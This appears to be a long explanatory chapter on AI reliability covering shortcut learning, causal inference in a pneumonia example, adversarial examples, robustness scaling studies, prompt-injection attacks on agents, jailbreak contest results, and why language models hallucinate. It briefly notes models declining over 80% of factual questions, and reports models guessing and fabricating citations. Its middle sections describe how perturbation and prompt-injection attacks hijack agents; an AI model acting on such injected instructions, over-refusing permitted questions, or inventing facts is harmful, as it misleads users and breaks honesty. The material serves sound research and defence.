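Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of example responses. Murray and colleagues compared them on three accidental patterns, including shorter answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. For each pattern, they added the triggering feature to a set of prompts and measured how much the answers changed. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them, and the researchers saw no simple trend with size. Three patterns in one family of models can't establish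 a general law, but they show that making a model fifty times larger doesn't necessarily remove a pattern it learned from its training data.

### Why a decision needs causes

In all these examples, someone who knew the true answer could see that the model was using the wrong cue. But accurate predictions can also lead to bad decisions, as in the radiotherapy example.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The rule matched the records but left out the treatment these patients received. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and tended to send patients who had it straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could safely go home would have denied asthma patients the care that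 had lowered their risk.

The rule is sound as a prediction under the usual care, but the same records can support more than one answer about what would happen under different care. Suppose that every asthma patient gets intensive care and 5% of them die, while every other patient gets ordinary care and 10% die. Two accounts fit these figures perfectly:

- Asthma makes pneumonia worse, and intensive care makes up for it. With ordinary care, 20% of the asthma patients would die.
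- Asthma patients see a doctor sooner, so their pneumonia is milder when they arrive, and intensive care adds nothing. With ordinary care, 5% would still die.

The hospital should keep asthma patients in intensive care if the first account is true, but give the beds to others if the second is. The records contain no asthma patient who received ordinary care, so the hospital cannot determine from them which account is right, no matter how much computation it uses.

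Having patients in both kinds of care isn't always enough either. Imagine records of 2,000 asthma patients, half of whom received intensive care, and suppose that 80 died in each half. Perhaps intensive care makes no difference. Or perhaps it halves the risk, and doctors gave it mostly to those who were already sicker. The hospital can tell these apart if it also recorded how ill each patient was on arrival:

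| Condition on arrival | Intensive care: patients (deaths) | Ordinary care: patients (deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 750 (75) | 250 (50) |
| Mild | 250 (5) | 750 (30) |

Severe cases died at a rate of 10% with intensive care and 20% without it, and mild cases at 2% and 4%. To estimate what would happen if everyone got care c, the hospital averages the death rates over all patients, using the share of each condition s:

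P(death if everyone gets c) = Σ P(death | c, s) × P(s)

Half the patients were severe cases and half were mild. The formula therefore gives death rates of 6% for intensive care and 12% for ordinary care, although the overall rate in the records was 8% for both.

Statisticians say that a causal effect is *identified* when the available data and the stated assumptions determine it. The formula needs data on patients in each condition under both kinds of care. It also assumes that, among patients in the same condition, nothing else that affects survival influenced which care they got. A large model can help when hundreds of measurements describe a condition instead of two categories, because it can estimate each death rate more accurately. But it can't show from the records that the measurements include everything that mattered. If doctors also chose care based on how frightened or confused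 a patient looked, and nobody wrote this down, the estimated effect may still be wrong.

An experiment avoids this assumption by assigning care at random, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. But doctors would rightly refuse to withhold intensive care from asthma patients if they believed it saved lives, so hospitals often have to make assumptions and defend them on medical grounds.

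The bank has the same difficulty with interest rates. In the earlier example, raising the rate made the loan worthwhile, as long as the customer's chance of repaying stayed the same. Past customers who paid more interest may well have defaulted more often. That could mean high payments push people into default, or only that officers charged more to customers they already considered risky. To find out, the bank could vary its rates slightly at random, within legal limits.

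### Remedies and their limits

Developers who know which cue is misleading can change the training objective. *Group DRO*, one of the methods Delzer and Bender compared, lowers the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. In the Waterbirds example where the shape is right 90% of the time, the background rule has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The shape rule scores 90% on both, so this method would favour it, although average accuracy on images like those in training would be five percentage points lower.

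A method called *deep feature reweighting* takes less computation because it retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. This can work only if the network has already learned the true cue alongside the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that a network learns both when exceptions to the shortcut are fairly common, but their proof shows that it may not when exceptions are extremely rare.

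Both methods also require someone to label the group of each example, and Delzer and Bender note that such labels are rarely available in practice. They found that rare groups make it hard to choose the right settings. If a developer keeps 200 images for this purpose and 5% are exceptions, that leaves only ten exceptions, about five for each kind of bird, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by 20 points. The most consistent method in their comparison adds altered copies of the training images to break the misleading link. Bender had helped develop that method, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

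Li and colleagues tried to avoid the need for group labels by reversing what the model predicts. A standard classifier estimates how probable each label is, given the image. Their *generative classifiers* estimate how probable the image is, given each label, and choose the label that explains it best. A model can't do this well by learning the background alone, because it has to account for the bird too. For a loan, a generative classifier would estimate how typical the whole application is of customers who repay and of customers who default.

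On Waterbirds, the generative classifier reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 32.2% for standard training. Three methods for reducing shortcuts, used without group labels, scored between 28.9% and 32.9%. The generative model was much larger than the standard one, but larger standard models did no better. On the toxic comments, where the two models compared had the same design and size, the generative approach raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4%.

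That gain came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary comments, from 91.4% to 79.8%. Li and colleagues also call the amount of computation needed to run these classifiers "impractically high" at present, particularly for images, where the model has to process many noisy copies of the picture for every possible label. In a simple simulation with a less reliable true cue, the generative method did worse than the standard one on both common and rare cases. Extra computing power can therefore help against shortcuts when developers use it for a different kind of training, but not on every problem.

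Balancing the groups does not always help. In Chou and Hoang's experiments with sums, the two-layer network learned the true rule in none of 30 runs when the shortcut was right half the time, in 43% of runs when it was right 70% of the time, and in 77% when it was right 90% of the time. For the simplest one-layer network, the success rate instead fell from 33% to 7% to zero as the shortcut became more accurate.

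Chou and Hoang suggest that the two-layer network first learns the shortcut, and that the lists it still gets wrong then produce most of the corrections. At a ratio of nine to one, those lists had about 17 times as strong an effect on the corrections as the others by the end of training. The second layer may give the network room to learn the true rule from them, whereas a one-layer network stays with the shortcut. The researchers have not tested this explanation by intervening in training.

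The networks that failed with balanced data had not learned to add up the numbers. They weren't relying on the shortcut, which is useless when it is right only half the time. On an easier version of the task, with numbers from 0 to 10, the same two-layer network learned the true rule in all ten runs with balanced data. On a harder version, the best one-layer network beat every two-layer network. The experiments used tiny models and artificial tasks, and did not try Group DRO or any other balancing method, so they don't justify leaving a bank's data unbalanced. The results are still a reason to test a balanced model on exceptions kept out of training before assuming that balancing has helped.

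## When small changes to the input change the decision

The hospital markers on the chest X-rays were not meant to fool a neural network, but someone who wants a particular decision can deliberately alter the input and search for the alteration that works best. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. This attacker needs no access to training, unlike someone who plants poisoned documents in the training data.

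Adversarial examples exploit *brittleness*, a tendency to change a correct answer when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Language models can also be brittle without an attacker, for instance by answering a reworded question differently. A bank would be exposed wherever it uses software to read what applicants submit, such as scanned payslips.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose the bank uses a very simple model to tell genuine payslips from forged ones. The model multiplies each number in the scanned image by a weight and adds up the results, and a high score means "genuine". A forger can change each number by at most ε. She increases the numbers with positive weights and decreases those with negative weights, so every change pushes the score up. With d numbers, the score rises by

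ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose each number lies between 0 and 1, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, which is the smallest step in a standard image file and too small for anyone to see. The score can then rise by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the payslip is genuine, that rise can take the model's probability that a forgery is genuine from 5% to 95%.

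Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their typical effect is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller. A bank that tested the model on slightly noisy scans would therefore find it very stable.

The effect of small deliberate changes depends heavily on the number of inputs. A credit model with only 30 fields would need weights of 0.71 for random changes to have the same typical effect as before. Deliberately changing every field by 1/255 would then raise its score by just 0.08, increasing a probability of 5% to about 5.4%.

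This linear picture leaves out a lot. In a neural network, the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels, so the formula holds only close to the original image, and an attacker has to recalculate the best direction after each small step. The number of inputs also doesn't determine the sum of the weights, so a model with 150,528 inputs could be stable if its weights were much smaller. Text has no tiny steps, because a word is either replaced or not, so an attacker has to use computing power to search through combinations of words.

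### Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

A model resists small changes if its output varies smoothly with its input. The *Lipschitz constant* measures this as the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower limit on this constant for models that fit noisy data closely. For n training examples with d inputs each and a model with p parameters, the limit is roughly

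√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithms, and with the inputs scaled so that a typical example has length 1.

About n parameters can be enough just to fit n examples. For a million images of the size above, that is a million parameters, and the limit is √150,528, or about 388. With 100 million parameters, the limit falls to about 39, and it reaches 1 only at about 150 billion parameters. Real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the number of parameters actually needed may be much lower.

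Size therefore matters, because a model with too few parameters can't fit noisy data both closely and smoothly. But enough parameters don't guarantee that training will find a smooth fit, since a large model can also fit the same data in many jagged ways. The theorem also applies only to models that fit some of the noise, such as wrong labels, and it assumes that the inputs are suitably spread out. Researchers have to attack larger models to learn whether they are harder to fool in practice.

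### What each side gains from more compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this with two families of language models. The ten Pythia models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters once converted into classifiers, and the Qwen2.5 models had between 0.5 and 14 billion. The six classification tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive and checking whether two passwords matched. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests.

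The researchers used three automated attacks that each added a short piece of text to the prompt. One tried random text. The other two searched for text that worked, and one of these used the target model's weights. The *attack success rate* was the share of cases that a model got right before the attack and wrong after it.

Larger models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack that used the weights succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on spam. Only the refusal of harmful requests improved steadily with size, and Howe and colleagues attribute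 this improvement to the safety training those models had already had.

Attackers got more predictable returns. Across models, sizes and attacks, the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker spent more compute.

Defenders can also use compute for *adversarial training*, which teaches a model the right answers to attacked inputs. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 training examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had dropped from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Adversarial training makes known attacks harder, but it doesn't prove that no small change will work, which certification methods can sometimes do.

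The protection carried over only partly to other attacks. When the added text came slightly before the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When the text came at the start, no model reliably resisted.

Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against models with different amounts of adversarial training. On the spam task, doubling the defence compute always increased the compute the attacker needed, but less than doubled it, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute. This held at every model size tested. However, larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defence compute, so the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend, but nobody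 has tested this with models anywhere near that size.

### A falling share for defence

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reached a more encouraging result from the same experiments. Canale used the published data for eight Pythia models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, to calculate how much compute it took to bring attack success on the spam task down to 10% and keep it there at the next check. This compute grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

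All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so their original training compute grew in proportion to N. The compute used for defence therefore fell as a share of original training compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The estimated exponents for three other tasks were also below 1, though one was too uncertain to classify.

The two findings are compatible because Canale held the attack fixed while the model grew, whereas Howe and colleagues held the model's size fixed while attacks and defences grew. Suppose a small model takes 1,000,000 units of compute to train and 3,000 more to defend against a given attack. With Canale's exponent of 0.60, a model a hundred times larger would need 3,000 × 100^0.60, or about 47,500 units, for the same protection. Since the larger model takes 100 million units to train, the compute needed for defence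 falls from 0.3% of the original training compute to about 0.05%.

Suppose the attacker now runs the attack for twice as long, and the defender must use four times as much computing power to keep up. Defending the small model then takes 12,000 units, and defending the large one takes 190,000. Defence takes a larger share of both budgets than before, but the share is still much smaller for the large model, at about 0.2% compared with 1.2% for the small one.

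Canale's paper is a single-author preprint, although he registered his method before looking at the outcomes. He notes that the smaller models went through more rounds of training, up to 60 compared with 5 for the largest, which probably overstated the computing power they needed and made the exponent look lower than it is. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The kind of attack used in training also mattered, since no model trained only against random text, whatever its size, got the stronger attack's success rate down to 10%.

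### When more practice attacks help less

Newer experiments on *agents* suggest that the variety of practice attacks can matter more than their number. Agents are language models that can take actions such as sending files or making payments. NIST, the American standards institute, describes *prompt injection*, also known as agent hijacking, as an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An email or a payslip could contain such instructions.

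Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes how researchers in Canada, China and Sweden compared two automated attack tools. Both tools attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tried three new attacks on both copies.

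At worst, the new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the other copy in 11 (27.5%). The test was small, and it was severe because the researchers had picked tasks that were known weak spots. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. This seems to be partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked, so the compute used to find more attacks mostly produced near-copies.

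The researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded against these agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their instructions about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The protected version of the small model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original, so its resistance did not come from refusing tasks.

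### Reasoning for longer under attack

Using more compute when a model makes a decision might also help, by giving it more chances to detect that something is wrong. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Zaremba and colleagues in which longer reasoning drove the success rate of several text attacks towards zero. But the rate at which altered images fooled o1-v, an OpenAI model that reads images, fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning tested.

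McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the altered input. An instruction to ignore suspicious content doesn't help if the alteration has already caused the model to misread the input. They expected extra reasoning to help most when the attacked input resembled something in the training data, as it would after adversarial training.

They tested this on 200 altered photographs. Each model had to pick the right label from a list, either straight away or after reasoning in writing:

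| Model | Trained on attacked images | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | No | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Lightly | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavily | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | No | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | No | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The last two models are much larger, with 90 and 72 billion parameters, but they chose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the others. At the researchers' strict 1% threshold, only the two models trained on attacked images showed a statistically significant improvement. The gains of LLaVA and Qwen would have passed the more common 5% threshold. With 200 photographs, the table is weak evidence that reasoning does not help unprotected models.

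In a second, more persuasive experiment, the attacker could see the model's weights and adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The researchers defended the models by adding a text description of the object and an instruction to trust the text if the image conflicted with it. Repeating the description takes more compute because the model has more text to process. With five repetitions, the average number of steps the attacker needed rose from 25 to 63 for the heavily trained model, but only from 7 to 9 for the lightly trained one and from 6 to 7 for the untrained one. When the attacker could make only smaller changes, repetition also helped the lightly trained model, raising the number of steps from 19 to 27.

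Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. With reasoning, the model given heavy adversarial training got 72.5% right, compared with 82.0% for the model given none. McDonald and colleagues also cite work that found longer reasoning can increase the risk when an attacker can read the reasoning or the model acts on its own.

Reasoning also made one commercial model more resistant to attack, but many attacks still succeeded. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes attacks on 15 commercial models by researchers at the technology company Cisco, including tests of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched on and off. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded against Grok 88.3% of the time without reasoning and 43.5% of the time with it.

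### Current success rates

The rate also depends heavily on how the attacker works. In their report on the Cisco tests, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, warn that success rates for single prompts may be too little to base security decisions on. Four of the models, all of which now have successors, show why:

| Model | Success of single-message attacks | Success of attacks over several messages |
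|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

A buyer would slightly prefer GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.6 based on single messages alone, but would prefer Claude based on longer conversations.

In a public competition in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, according to The Decoder. All 22 models failed at least some of the time. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports similar results from a later public contest on hidden instructions, in which 13 leading models faced more than 272,000 attacks and every model failed at least once.

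Gray Swan, the security company that organised both contests, now publishes its results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the company's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The overall rate is close to that of 2025, but the tasks, the models and the attackers' skills have all changed, so models may still have improved.

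A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 4% after 15 attempts and about 95% after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent. About three quarters of the participants in November never succeeded, while skilled attackers learn from their failures.

Gray Swan measures how often at least one of up to 15 prompt injection attacks works. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These models differ in their safety training as well as their size, so the gaps can't be attributed to computing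 power. Still, a bank's choice of model can change its exposure to these attacks about fortyfold.

The bank can also limit the number of attempts. A forger who has to submit a new loan application for each try won't get many, and the bank may notice her. But she may not need to practise on the bank's own system. The 200 altered photographs in McDonald and colleagues' test were made by attacking other models, yet they fooled models the attackers had never had access to. If the bank's model is public, or resembles a public one, the forger can practise on the public model at home for as long as she can pay for the computing power.

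## Why language models state false facts and cite false sources

A language model can get facts wrong even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters. Researchers asked it for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

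In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token. The result is a *base model*, and developers try to remove its falsehoods in later training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining makes models tend to state falsehoods even when the training text has no errors, and that the usual ways of scoring models then reward guessing.

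### Why likely text includes falsehoods

A date is almost certain to follow the words "Adam Kalai was born on". If the training text never gave his birthday, a base model keeps its loss low by spreading probability over all dates, so the date it produces is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any base model can act as the judge if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is

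generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the accepted statements occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training distribution.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, and every statement gives one person's birthday. With 365 possible dates, 1,000 statements are true and 364,000 are false. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays perfectly and has no information about the other 200. It produces statements about each person equally often, so for each of those 200 people it spreads a probability of 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates. Each statement about them therefore has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

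As a judge, the model therefore rejects all 200 of those people's true birthdays. True statements are half the test and the model gets a fifth of them wrong, so its judging error is 10%. The accepted statements make up 80% of both the model's output and the training distribution, so δ is zero. The theorem doubles the judging error to 20% because true and false statements each make up only half of the judging test. It implies that at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%, of the statements the model produces are false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because 364 of every 365 statements about the 200 people are wrong.

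The model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever one of the 200 came up. But then a fifth of its output would be a sentence that never appears in this example's training text, which would raise δ to 20% and remove the lower limit. So the theorem applies to models that closely imitate their training text, as pretraining makes them do. It does not establish what later training can achieve.

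### Facts that appear once

An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing gives the approximate share of facts that are missing from a training set, even though nobody can list them. Suppose the training text contains 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If the next question about a birthday comes from the same distribution as the text, there is about a 20% chance that the answer is not in the text.

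To see why, we can shuffle the new mention in with the old ones. Each mention in the pile is then equally likely to be the new one. The new mention is of an unseen person exactly when that person appears only once in the pile, so the chance of this is the share of mentions whose person appears only once.

A model can do no better than guess at a birthday it has never seen, so its error rate should be at least about 20% too. The full result for arbitrary facts of this kind, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

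error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of mentions that appear once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. With N at 100 million and δ at zero, the limit is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With only 10,000 mentions the third term would be 90%, and the formula would say nothing.

The number of birthdays that appear once in the training data helps estimate how many the model never saw. The ones that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised them. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is almost as low as the limit, so the limit cannot be raised much.

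The formula does not include the number of parameters or the amount of computation, so a larger model trained on the same text faces the same limit. More text can help if it repeats facts that were rare before, but it can also add new rare facts. An archive of obituaries, for example, would add thousands of people whose birthdays appear only once. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because every capital appears many times in the training text.

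The formula explains invented birthdays better than invented references. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly, on their authors' web pages and in other people's reference lists, yet language models have often made up publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

Extra computation can correct some errors of this second sort, where the information is available but the model is poorly suited to the task. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. The model processes tokens rather than single letters, so counting letters is awkward for it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one.

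### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, but most tests don't reward this. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests of language models and found that only one gave any credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

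A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. So the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. A penalty of 9 would suit a bank that loses €9,000 from a wrong answer and gains €1,000 from a right one.

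Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back in a hospital. They tested the idea on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, and o4-mini, which rarely does:

| Instruction | Result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about scoring | Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| None about scoring | Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
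| None about scoring | No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Guess if unsure | Correct | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Guess if unsure | Wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Guess if unsure | No answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini until both models are told to guess, and then GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. GPT-5-mini's earlier abstentions were reasonable, because when it answered the extra 62% of questions, only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right.

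With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2, based on the results in the first two rows. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score higher than both, at zero, but would be useless for answering questions.

More computation can also help a model abstain. In a second experiment, each model answered every question twice and checked whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer; otherwise it said "I don't know". This takes three runs instead of one. According to the published scores, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of all questions, and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. Correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who chose between methods by accuracy would therefore reject this one, even though it removed about two thirds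 of the wrong answers.

When the instructions stated the scoring, the check raised the scores of all four models tested at every penalty. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even with the penalty stated, because they still answered too many questions they should have declined.

### Longer reasoning about a missing fact

The check uses extra computation to compare answers. Giving a model more time to reason about a single answer works less well for factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without web access. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, but left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it had made them decline over 80% of the questions.

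For most models, longer reasoning brought little or no gain in accuracy. At its highest setting, o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost the same accuracy. But Gemini 2.5 improved by more than six percentage points on SimpleQA when its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limit had often cut its reasoning short. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

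False answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. They fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for one version of DeepSeek-R1.

Longer reasoning raised or lowered the number of false answers mainly by changing how often the models answered. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined when it reasoned less. When longer reasoning kept Grok-3 mini from giving a false answer, the model usually declined the question, and it found the right answer in only about 7% of these cases.

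The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how a language model can come to state a false fact. In one case, its reasoning about when a researcher had received an honour began with "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, and ended by treating 2005 as fairly certain, though that year was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning can't give a fixed model information about the answer that it doesn't already contain. If the weights contain no information about someone's birthday, the model has a one in 365 chance of naming it, however long it reasons. Reasoning can still help when the model contains the fact but has trouble retrieving it, or when the answer follows from other facts. All 14 models have newer successors, which may be better at recognising when they should stop.

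### What "inevitable" covers

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no method can completely stop language models of any kind from making false statements. They defined a formal world in which each question has exactly one right answer, given by a function that a computer could in principle calculate. A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

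The proof lists all the models, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and all the questions. It defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. In a stronger version, the right answer to each question also differs from the answers of all the earlier models on the list, so model 50 is wrong about question 50 and every question after it. The result also applies to larger models, because they are already on the list.

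The argument by Xu and colleagues works because they define the correct answers to contradict the models' answers. Facts such as birthdays and court decisions don't depend on a model's output. They reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. This conclusion holds for a model that has to solve every problem a computer could solve, but a bank needs a model to solve far fewer.

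They also give less artificial examples, such as listing every string of n letters that uses only a and b. There are 2^n such strings, over a trillion when n is 40, so a model with limited time can't finish. Doubling the computing power allows n to grow by only one.

OpenAI replies that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. It would never state a falsehood if the database was correct. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say their theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside sources, though they doubt how well that works on a large scale.

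Another reply is that unavoidable errors may be very rare, as Suzuki suggests with the phrase "statistically negligible." Suppose a model is wrong about every question longer than 10,000 words and right about all the others. It is wrong about infinitely many questions and right about only a finite number. But if one in a million of the questions users ask is that long, the model's error rate in use is one in a million, so the theorem sets no minimum on that rate.

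The dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable is partly about definitions, which differ between proofs. In Xu and colleagues' formal world, "I don't know" is a wrong answer unless it is the one right answer. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that could appear in the documents a model learns from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it's true.

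These results don't rule out building a system that searches for what it doesn't know and declines to answer when it finds nothing, but they also don't show that existing systems do this well.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and the reply was yes. A search of a legal database would have shown that the decisions didn't exist.

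A real court decision cited for a claim it doesn't support is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for both faults. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for factual claims.

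For each of the first three fields, the researchers used 100 opening questions and took up to five claims from every answer. An automated judge looked up the cited source, read the full text where it could, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not support it. For programming, the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist, and counted whole answers instead of single claims.

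Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. On research questions, the researchers also reported the two faults separately:

| Model | Web search | Wrong or missing source | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |
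| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong sources, but about half the time GPT-5.2 still made claims that its sources didn't support. One reason is that many research papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Better access to documents might therefore help more than a larger model. Search also slightly raised GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions and Opus 4.5's on programming.

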